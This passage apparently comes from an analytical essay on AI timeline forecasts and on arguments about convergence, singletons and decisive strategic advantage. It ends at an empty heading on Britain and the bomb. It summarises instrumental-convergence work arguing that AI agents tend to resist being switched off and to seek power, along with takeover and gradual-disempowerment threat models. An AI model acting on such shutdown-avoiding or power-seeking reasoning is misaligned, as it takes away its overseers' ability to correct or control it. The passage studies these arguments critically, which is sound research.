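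The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, comes closest to forecasting a singularity-sized change. Experts gave an 11 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would be as important as the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 8.5 per cent. Both groups had raised their estimates of AI's importance since the previous summer. A change that large might come gradually, so these figures don't measure belief in runaway growth.

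*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. People can hold that view and still think an explosion unlikely, since even a small chance of catastrophe may justify caution.

### Predictions from Good to Kurzweil

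Some writers have given dates. (Von Foerster's November 2026 and Roodman's 2047 came from curves fitted to world population and output, but the methods below are different.)

In 1965, Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. This date was an informed guess about technology, since his argument contains no quantities from which to calculate one. No such machine was built, but "more likely than not" may mean little more than 50 per cent, and one miss at those odds is weak evidence against a forecaster.

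In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he expected runaway change to begin soon after such intelligence appeared. Superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005, but for the later limit to hold too, an intelligence that surpasses humans in general, not just in particular fields, would have to arrive within the next four years.

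*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) bases its predicted date on a model of saving and investment. In the model, growth depends on the fraction of the world's capital used to make more capital, divided by the fraction of the returns that investors keep. Hanson estimated that this ratio rose from 13 per cent in 1750 to 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. Growth rises steeply as the ratio approaches 100 per cent. With his other figures for 1995 unchanged, consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year at a ratio of 68 per cent, by 13 per cent at 90 per cent and by 29 per cent at 95 per cent.

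Hanson expected fast growth in "roughly another century and a half", or about 2150. If the ratio kept rising as it did between 1905 and 1995, it would reach 100 per cent in 160 years, which is close to his estimate. A single technology could bring the date forward only by raising the return on the worst investment anyone still makes, so it would have to improve almost every kind of capital. He doubted that any one technology could do this quickly, though a machine able to do nearly all human work would come much closer than computers had.

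Nobody can check the model's date for more than a century, but investment returns could give an earlier sign, because growth of 13 per cent a year would require investors to earn about 16 per cent on ordinary projects. Hanson's other model from 1998, the sequence of growth modes, pointed to a transition within the next century, so his two methods gave different dates.

In 2005, Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and set the Singularity for 2045. He had already bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, which requires it to be taken for a person in conversation. He based the 2045 date on a projection of the falling price of computing. He calculated that by then $1,000 would buy as much computation as all human brains together perform. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machines built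 that year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

His prediction specifies an amount of hardware, and he assumes that intelligence will follow. Neither date has arrived. The first looks much less eccentric than it did in 2005, though the Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimate that if AI outperforms most professionals at non-physical work this century, it will first do so around 2050.

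### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and develops into superintelligence during 2027. One method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI could complete to the point where AI could do any coding task that the best engineer could. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so the date was not necessarily every author's own forecast.

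The authors have since revised their forecasts several times:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI can replace all human coders | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | AI can replace all human AI researchers | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | The same | Probably 2027 (all authors) |

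Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which few forecasters do. They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Scores on a test of fixing software bugs had reached 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, against a forecast of 85. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. They estimated that AI had sped up research less than predicted, mainly because they now think the speedup was smaller at the start than they had assumed.

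The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast date for AI replacing coders more than a year earlier. The November revision was more dramatic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied most on METR's report of the speed-up at Anthropic. They calculated that the use of AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a level reached five months earlier than in their scenario. Less than three months before, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this had been less than 4 per cent.

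The authors were right to change their forecast after a surprise like that, but the surprise is also a sign that their model was missing something important, and they say they have reached no strong conclusion about what. Any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times would not have surprised METR itself. If Anthropic sped up mainly because it adopted reasoning training later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggests, the new forecast loses its main support. The authors' simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several of them use Anthropic's own figures and so do not independently confirm the forecast.

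The scenario's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 is still open. For it to come true, models would have to become much better at finding new ideas than they were in Epoch AI's October test. The forecast will have succeeded or failed by the end of 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development, a case the forecast excludes.

### What a track record can establish

Only one of these five forecasts has reached its deadline, so there is almost no record to judge anyone's skill at predicting an intelligence explosion by. Researchers can instead score forecasters on more ordinary questions and hope that the skill carries over.

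The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey designed around the possibility of an explosion. The median expert expected AI to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had collectively solved three of them already, so the jump was smaller than it seemed.

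The same thing happened the following spring. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours. But forecasters have also overestimated AI. Those in another survey expected a score of 88 per cent on the bug-fixing test by the end of 2025, and the best model scored 81.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 short-term questions they had answered in 2022, and found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well. The two groups differed sharply about larger changes. In the same tournament, specialists gave a 9 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, while superforecasters gave 1 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's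 *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their similar accuracy on short-term questions does not show which group to believe about the long term.

Past errors in forecasting AI's test scores are a reason to widen the range of dates predicted for more capable AI, but not to expect a runaway. A forecaster can underestimate how quickly AI improves and still be right that research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up.

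### What agreement adds

Agreement among experts who have all read the same few arguments is much weaker evidence than agreement among experts who reached the same conclusion separately after seeing different things. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. If several people revised their forecasts in the same month because they were all reacting to METR's report, their revisions reflect one new piece of evidence and do not independently confirm each other.

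Researchers at AI companies have information of their own. Field and colleagues found that these researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People in the companies said they had watched progress overcome one objection after another. But believers in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics face pressure in the other direction. One interviewee said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The social pressures on each group favour the view it already holds, so counting how many people hold each view can't settle the disagreement.

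*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* shows how far the idea has moved from the fringe. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They agree that automating research could compress years of progress into months, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will. Their agreement is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it shouldn't make someone who has already weighed the evidence think it much more likely. Two of the paper's other authors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also wrote Forethought's estimates of the returns to AI research, so treating those estimates and their agreement as separate evidence would count the same work twice. Pachocki and Clark may know more from unpublished company records, but outsiders would learn far more from those records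 than from the two men's endorsement.

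## Arguments that growth has a single endpoint

Growth could converge on one endpoint in three ways. Rivals could come to use the same means, as nearly all armies now use rifles. They could come to hold the same values. Or power could pass to a single body, such as a world government. Any of these can happen without the others, since two armies with identical rifles may fight for opposite causes, and an emperor may rule peoples with different values.

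### The Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, made the earliest argument of this kind. He finished *The Phenomenon of Man* around 1940, but his superiors would not let him publish it, and it came out only in 1955, the year he died. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, calls him "almost surely the first" to discuss technological progress accelerating to a Singularity in which human intelligence becomes superintelligence. In outline, Teilhard's reasoning was:

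1. Over time, matter has formed more and more complex things, from molecules to cells, animals and brains.
2. More complex things are more conscious.
3. People live on a closed globe, so growing numbers and better communications press them together, until their thinking forms a single layer around the planet, which he called the noosphere.
4. So consciousness will keep concentrating until it reaches a final unity, the Omega Point.

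Teilhard did not expect individual minds to dissolve into this unity. The Dialogue Institute's *Teilhard* quotes him describing the Omega Point as "Hyper-Personal" and calling it a mistake to look for the future in anything impersonal.

In a well-known 1961 review, the biologist Peter Medawar called most of the book nonsense and complained that Teilhard used scientific words such as "energy" without their scientific meaning. The argument also has a gap at the third step. Pressing people together connects them, but connected people can still disagree, and neighbours have often gone to war. Teilhard partly concedes this near the end of the book, where he allows that humanity might split, with only part of it going on to Omega.

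### Wendt's world state

In the political scientist Alexander Wendt's version, war and the desire for respect drive the convergence. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. People and groups want recognition, which means that others accept that they count and may not be killed at will. They want this about as much as they want physical safety.
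2. An order that recognises some people and not others is unstable, because the excluded resist when they can. Even the masters gain little, since respect from someone they regard as worthless is itself worthless.
3. Where no authority stands above states, each has to arm against the others, and this competition makes war more and more destructive.
4. So states will keep changing their arrangements until everyone has recognition and a common power enforces it, which is a world state.

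He divides the process into five stages and argues that all but the last break down.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; they treat one another as enemies | Conquered peoples rebel, and equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | One another's sovereignty, though limited wars continue | Wars grow costlier, and people dislike dying in them |
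| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of a rogue state |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave, rearm and withdraw its recognition |
| World state | A common authority that enforces recognition | In Wendt's view, it does last |

The world state could be quite loose. Countries might keep their own armies, cultures and economies, and the state would not need a single leader. Wendt thinks a completed European Union would qualify if it covered the whole world. He guesses that a world state will take 100 to 200 years but says his argument doesn't depend on the date.

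Fear of war would not be enough to bring this about. Wendt takes up the philosopher Gregory Kavka's point that a country which launches a nuclear attack can't expect to survive the reply. Nuclear states may therefore prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. This is why Wendt needs the first two premises. If mutual recognition gradually makes people think of foreigners as part of the same "we", governments may accept a common authority that they would never accept out of fear alone.

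Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt has abandoned the central idea of constructivism, the school of thought he helped to found. Constructivists hold that people make the political structures they live under and can change them. History may therefore go backwards as well as forwards, so a world state is possible but not inevitable. Wendt replies that people's choices affect how a world state comes about, but not whether it does. He allows for setbacks and says only that any step backwards will eventually be balanced by two steps forward. Because he sets no deadline, it is hard to see what setback could count as evidence against his claim.

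Wendt's "inevitable" is also weaker than it sounds. He compares the process to a puppy growing into a dog, which is inevitable unless disease or death interrupts it. But the weapons that are supposed to push states together could also destroy them. A third problem is that Wendt accepts that people want recognition for being special as well as for being equal, and that such demands never end. No world state can satisfy two nations that each want to be the greatest. He thinks it is enough if they pursue this peacefully, but Quebec and Catalonia have both tried to secede by voting, and a peaceful secession would also end a world state.

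Wendt (2015) still defended the conclusion in a talk more than a decade later. If he is right, only power over the use of force will converge, and this will not require any acceleration.

### Different goals, same means

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of almost any design would protect themselves, acquire resources and try to improve themselves, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. The argument is short:

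1. An agent has some final goal, which could be almost anything.
2. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that survives, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, and has better technology and more resources.
3. A capable agent will notice this.
4. So capable agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means.

Counting the possible outcomes shows why this is plausible. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to keep running in three cases out of four. If a running agent can choose among 99 outcomes, that rises to 99 cases out of 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems along these lines in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

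How much this shows depends on the choices the agent faces. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He found a bias towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving their own desires, and towards choices that keep more options open later. He did not find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or self-improvement. Developers also don't pick an AI system's goals at random. They train it, and a system that they have successfully trained to accept being switched off is not a fair draw from all possible goals. (Whether they can reliably succeed is another matter.)

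Bostrom denies that values converge. He pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Two agents with different final goals could both want all the steel in the world, which would make them rivals. Whether the steel became paperclips or hospitals would depend on which agent won, though the difference may not matter much to people who needed the steel themselves.

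### What competition leaves behind

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) argues that competition can destroy values that all the competitors share. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each could earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each one's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when they all pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone runs one, every farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches his off earns $999, while the rest earn $699. Every other farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, they earn nothing again.

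Alexander thinks the pattern is very general:

1. Rivals compete for something, such as profit, votes or territory.
2. From time to time, one of them can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else that it values.
3. Those that make the sacrifice outcompete the rest, which have to copy them or disappear.
4. So, if nothing interferes, only what helps in the competition survives.

Alexander lists four things that limit this competition: spare resources, physical limits (an overworked slave dies), the need to please customers and voters, and coordination, such as a government fining farmers who switch off their filters. He worries that technology will weaken most of these. He hopes for a well-meaning superintelligence strong enough to end the competition, which would prevent one endpoint by bringing about another, a singleton.

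The English philosopher Nick Land regards capitalism and artificial intelligence as a single process that is escaping human control, and he does not want anyone to stop it. He also rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In his view, the drives that Omohundro listed are the only real purposes, because nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating instrumental ones. If he is right, agents that converge on the same means would also converge on the same values.

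But an exaggerated instrumental value is a new value. Even if a taste for sound once helped our ancestors survive, people now play the cello for its own sake, and some neglect their health and income to do it. Different lineages could exaggerate different things, which would produce many final values rather than one.

### An economy without customers

*Ascended Economy?*, a Slate Star Codex essay that credits Land as an inspiration, applies the argument to companies. Alexander imagines a firm that makes car batteries. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its final customer wants to drive a child to soccer practice. The firm then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the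 batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. The economy may keep growing even though its growth no longer serves anybody.

He gives a small-scale example in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to get steel. The two could trade forever and fill the universe with steel and robots.

Alexander raises the main objection himself. The first companies had to sell to people, and later companies sell to those companies, so every chain of demand should lead back to a human. Likewise, people should always be the stockholders of last resort. He thinks this could fail mainly through accidents. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from a person, and each layer serves 99 per cent of what the next one wants, the mine serves about 37 per cent of what the person wants. A reader added that even if AI made nearly everyone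 obsolete, the few million people who owned the first AI systems would still be exceptionally rich consumers.

He does not expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build such an economy. The essay is more useful as a test of the general argument, which depends on sacrifices continuing to bring an advantage at every step. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019) that people who hold most of the world's resources could often keep their share by copying their rivals' strategies.

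Suppose art lovers own 90 per cent of all wealth, and people who care only about growth own 10 per cent. If the art lovers postpone spending on art and invest exactly as the others do, they still own 90 per cent when the competition ends. If they instead spend an extra 1 per cent of their wealth on art each year, the two groups have equal wealth after about 220 years. So values can survive competition if acting on them takes little enough wealth, if their holders can wait, or if the competition stops. Christiano discusses many ways in which copying a competitor's strategy might fail, for example if some strategies are open only to people with no scruples.

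### Arthur's urn

All these arguments assume that the process leads to the same place however it starts. The economist W. Brian Arthur spent the 1980s studying self-reinforcing processes that do not. He started with an urn model that probability theorists had known for decades. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

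If the first ball is blue, the chance of blue on the next draw rises to two-thirds. Hand explains in *History Matters* that the share of blue balls settles down after a while, because one more ball makes little difference to an urn that already holds many. But the share could settle anywhere. A final share of 10 per cent blue is exactly as likely as 50 or 90 per cent, and the early draws mostly decide which it will be.

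In *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher vary the strength of the feedback by changing an exponent p. The chance that a colour gains the next ball is proportional to the number of balls it already has, raised to the power p. This p corresponds to the growth exponent in dA/dt = kA^p, because two rivals that each grow by that equation follow the average path of the two colours.

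| Exponent p | How each rival grows | Their long-run shares |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Slower than exponentially | Half each, whatever the start |
| Exactly 1 | Exponentially | Settle at a level that chance decides |
| Above 1 | Hyperbolically | One takes nearly everything, and early luck can decide which |

Suppose p is 2, and the urn has 200 balls of one colour and 100 of the other. By the time it holds 10,000 balls, the smaller colour has about 197, so its share has fallen from a third to 2 per cent. Its count never gets much beyond 200, however many balls are drawn.

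This model is hard to reconcile with a runaway that has a single endpoint. In it, rivals reach the same shares from any starting point only when feedback is too weak for a runaway. Feedback strong enough for a runaway magnifies small early differences, so the endpoint depends on chance.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it, but nobody could have predicted which side, because something as small as a dog running into the road might have settled it. Britain and Japan drive on the left, and France and the United States on the right. Arthur (1994), in *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, writes that he found the same features wherever success reinforced itself. There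 was usually more than one possible long-run outcome, the one that happened tended to lock in, and it was not necessarily the best.

A head start makes a technology more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Hand uses the urn to model competition among three nuclear reactor designs. The light-water design starts with four balls, because the US Navy had already studied it for submarines, and the other two start with one each. In ten runs of 30 draws each, light water finished first nine times, with a share of 47 to 81 per cent, and last once. Its real-world share was about 70 per cent.

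The urn leaves out quality, since red balls are no better than blue ones. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the best-known historical examples, and argue in particular that the evidence against the QWERTY keyboard is poor. If a rival design were much better, somebody would profit by getting people to switch. This seems right for large differences in quality but less so for small ones, so convergence is most believable where one solution is far better than the rest.

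The model also gives some support to the view that there will be a single winner, whoever that is. When p is above 1, power converges on one winner, leaving open only who wins and therefore what values the winner has.

### Replaying the tape of life

Biologists have had the same argument about evolution. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils in Canada about half a billion years old. It contains many strange animals that left no descendants, and Gould saw no sign that the survivors had been better designed. He concluded that if we could replay the history of life, almost everything would come out differently, and probably nothing like a human being would appear.

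Simon Conway Morris, who had done much of the research on those fossils, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he lists hundreds of cases in which separate lineages evolved the same feature. Octopuses and mammals, for example, both have eyes that work like cameras, which their last common ancestor lacked. Conway Morris argues that only a few designs work well, so lineages repeatedly evolve them, and that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

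One experiment supports both of them. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and kept them in identical conditions. All 12 came to grow faster, and their cells became larger. But after about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical in its flask that the others could not use. Lenski's team had frozen samples along the way, so they could restart evolution from earlier points. The ability evolved again mainly from later samples of that population, which suggests that it depended on earlier mutations that the other populations happened not to have.

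Evolution seems to repeat itself when the problem is the same and the steps to the solution are short. Human-like intelligence is a poor candidate for repeated evolution, since as far as we know it has evolved only once. New Zealand had almost no land mammals for tens of millions of years, and birds such as the kiwi and the moa evolved there, but nothing with human-like intelligence did. Technology looks more repeatable, perhaps because inventors share ideas. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

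### Many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, believes in this sort of convergence. In *The Inevitable* (2016), he says telephones were bound to come but the iPhone was not. But he rejects the idea that AI is progressing towards superintelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence has no single scale, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do. He expects AI to develop into many kinds of mind, each good at different things.

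The objection works against drawing one line from mice through Einstein to machines. It doesn't rule out a machine that beats people on every scale at once, which is how Good defined his ultraintelligent machine. If one student gets higher marks than another in every subject, we can say who did better without agreeing on how to weight the subjects. Kelly replies that engineering involves trade-offs, so no mind can be best at everything. That is probably true among machines that use equal resources, but a data centre uses far more power than a brain. His argument is stronger against a single endpoint than against a runaway, because if minds can improve in many directions, two of them may both far surpass us and have little in common.

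### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt both claims. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting them, and expect adoption to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that a very capable system gains power only if people give it authority, and they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

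They also answer the argument from competition. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a good safety record and prospered, while Uber and Cruise had serious accidents and gave up. Competition preserved safety in this case because regulators and the public punished unsafe companies, whereas the fish farmers had nobody to punish them.

Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for institutions to approve. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would also do little to slow research inside AI companies, which adopt their own products first. Later that year, writers from both sides agreed in a joint essay that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about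 whether and when such systems will exist.

The comparison with electricity fits a modest kind of convergence, because nearly every country adopted electricity, but countries such as Norway and North Korea are still very different.

### Losing control without a winner

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a quieter route to a bad endpoint in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Nothing in it requires an intelligence explosion, a single dominant system or an AI that plots against anyone. Their argument runs:

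1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use it, even if many of their members would rather not.
4. So these institutions will have less and less reason to serve people, who may lose their influence permanently.

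Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less. The economy, the state and culture can also make one another worse. Companies that earn their money without workers can pay for lobbying, new laws can then favour automation, and AI-written media can make the change seem natural.

A serious objection to the claim that the loss must be permanent is that people would still own the companies and have votes, and could use AI advisers to warn them of what was happening. But shares and votes depend on courts, police and armies to enforce them, and those are among the institutions that would no longer need people. Warnings may not be enough either, since the fish farmers could see what was happening to the lake and still did not prevent it.

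How likely this is depends mainly on the second premise. If some essential work always needs people, they keep their bargaining power, just as an unautomated task holds back growth in the economists' models. If none does, people could lose power nearly everywhere at about the same time, while the companies, states and AI systems that gained it continued to compete and pursue different goals.

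## Whether one developer or system pulls ahead of the rest

In gradual disempowerment, companies, states and AI systems go on competing after people have lost control. That competition could end if one developer or AI system got so far ahead that nobody could catch up. How likely that is depends on the shape of growth and on how quickly rivals can copy the leader.

### Singletons and decisive leads

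A world without rivals at the top is usually called a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its territory, such as taxes.

A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all be singletons. Bostrom also counts a world where every advanced culture has come to hold the same basic values. We can therefore infer very little about what life would be like from knowing that a singleton exists. It might do nothing except prevent wars, and leave people to pursue thousands of different goals.

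Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He relies partly on the long trend from bands to chiefdoms to states, which is weak evidence for a single world state. He also expects better surveillance to help a singleton stay in power, perhaps forever, though cryptography might make some kinds harder to establish. A singleton could end arms races. But if it were badly run, people could not leave for another country, and no neighbouring state could overtake it.

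Countries could form a singleton by agreement, or one developer could impose one after gaining what Bostrom's 2014 book calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises this as a big enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. The size of the lead needed depends on how capable everyone else is. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

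Bostrom compares the leading project's head start with the length of the transition to superintelligence. In the historical examples he looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the transition takes a week, a project with a six-month lead finishes before its nearest rival begins, but if it takes ten years, the rival is close behind for most of that time.

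Paul Christiano, who replied to Grace's summary, thought a decisive lead unlikely because a small group would need an enormous gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive. Such a team usually does better by selling its technology, which then spreads.

The leading teams are no longer small. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $70 billion a year. On Christiano's arithmetic, it would need a 140-fold gain, which is still enormous but much less far-fetched than 10,000-fold. One reader objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world, only to overpower its armies. Christiano replied that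 governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it start seizing theirs.

### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether a single system might go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously.

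Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the best ones secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood that better computer tools would help his team build even better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

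Yudkowsky thought the feedback in Engelbart's case had been too weak. A mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements.

His best argument was that one AI's improvements would be hard to share with others. An AI that rewrites its own code benefits at once, but transferring the change to a differently built system takes a lot of extra work, because even two AIs that have each just seen their first apple may store the idea in forms the other can't use. In 2008, people writing an AI program almost never bought ready-made knowledge to plug into it. They started from data and let the program learn everything again. If that continued, improvements would compound inside the system that made them.

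Hanson replied that this is what a young technology looks like. Designs vary widely at first, then standards settle, and groups that share a standard outdo those who start from scratch alone. He also saw no precedent for a program going from unimportant to world-conquering in a week, which by his count would require doubling its capability sixty times. Yudkowsky said he expected some years of progress before the critical point, and that his argument would hold equally well if the rise took two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that the world might then have a year to destroy the system. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

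So far, Hanson has been closer to right about sharing. Today's leading language models are mostly variations on one design, they learn from much of the same text, and they can exchange results in plain English. Hanson also said that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what people already know, and training on text does that. But he defended a project that entered common-sense facts by hand, and he called the idea that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence "pure fantasy". Language models have come much closer to that than he expected. Yudkowsky's main claim remains untested, because people still find most of the ideas that improve AI.

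In their debate, Hanson listed the conditions that let one competitor leave the others behind, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them. Competitors stay close together when information leaks and standards are shared. One can pull ahead when a design depends on a few crucial choices, or when the first to reach a resource can seize and defend it.

Yudkowsky added that sharing matters most when progress is moderately steep. If progress is smooth, nobody wins outright even when developers keep everything secret. If it contains sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky believed AI progress did, one discovery can put a developer out of reach even if it had shared everything it knew until then. In between, one developer pulls far ahead only if the others can't or don't share. In that case, expecting a winner-take-all race can bring one about, which was Hanson's main worry.

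### Growth curves and copying

The equation dA/dt = A^p illustrates the middle case. Suppose two developers follow it, one starting at A = 1.1 and the other at A = 1.0. The table compares them at time 0.9, without copying and with the follower copying the leader at two speeds. If a unit of time is a year, slow copying on its own would halve the gap every four months, and fast copying every seven weeks.

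| Growth exponent p | Levels without copying | Ratio without copying | Ratio with slow copying | Ratio with fast copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.25 and 2.10 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.71 and 2.46 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 110 and 10 | 11 | 2.3 | 1.10 |

With an exponent of 1/2, the follower catches up a little without any help. With an exponent of 1, it stays proportionally 10 per cent behind. With an exponent of 2, a 10 per cent head start becomes an elevenfold advantage, so early luck can decide who wins, as in Arthur's urn model.

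Without copying, the follower stays about five weeks behind in all three rows, because two developers on the same curve reach each level the same length of time apart. Only the amount the leader achieves in those five weeks changes. This is why Ord warns that self-improving AI would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

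Copying narrows the gap in every row, but only temporarily at an exponent of 2. With fast copying, the leader's advantage shrinks to about 1 per cent by the time both developers have reached level 5, then climbs back to 10 per cent because hyperbolic growth eventually outpaces copying at a fixed speed. The follower might keep up if its own AI did the copying, since copying would then get faster too, but the leader's AI might equally get better at keeping secrets.

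A large lead can also disappear. If the leader reaches some ceiling at level 110 and stops there, the follower arrives five weeks later even without copying the leader. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to use those weeks to hold the follower back. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a country that automates AI research first could turn a small lead into a large one, interfere with its rivals' AI projects, and build up an economic and then a military advantage. Whether a leader would do this depends partly on its goals, so it can't be determined by mathematics alone.

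### Britain and the bomb

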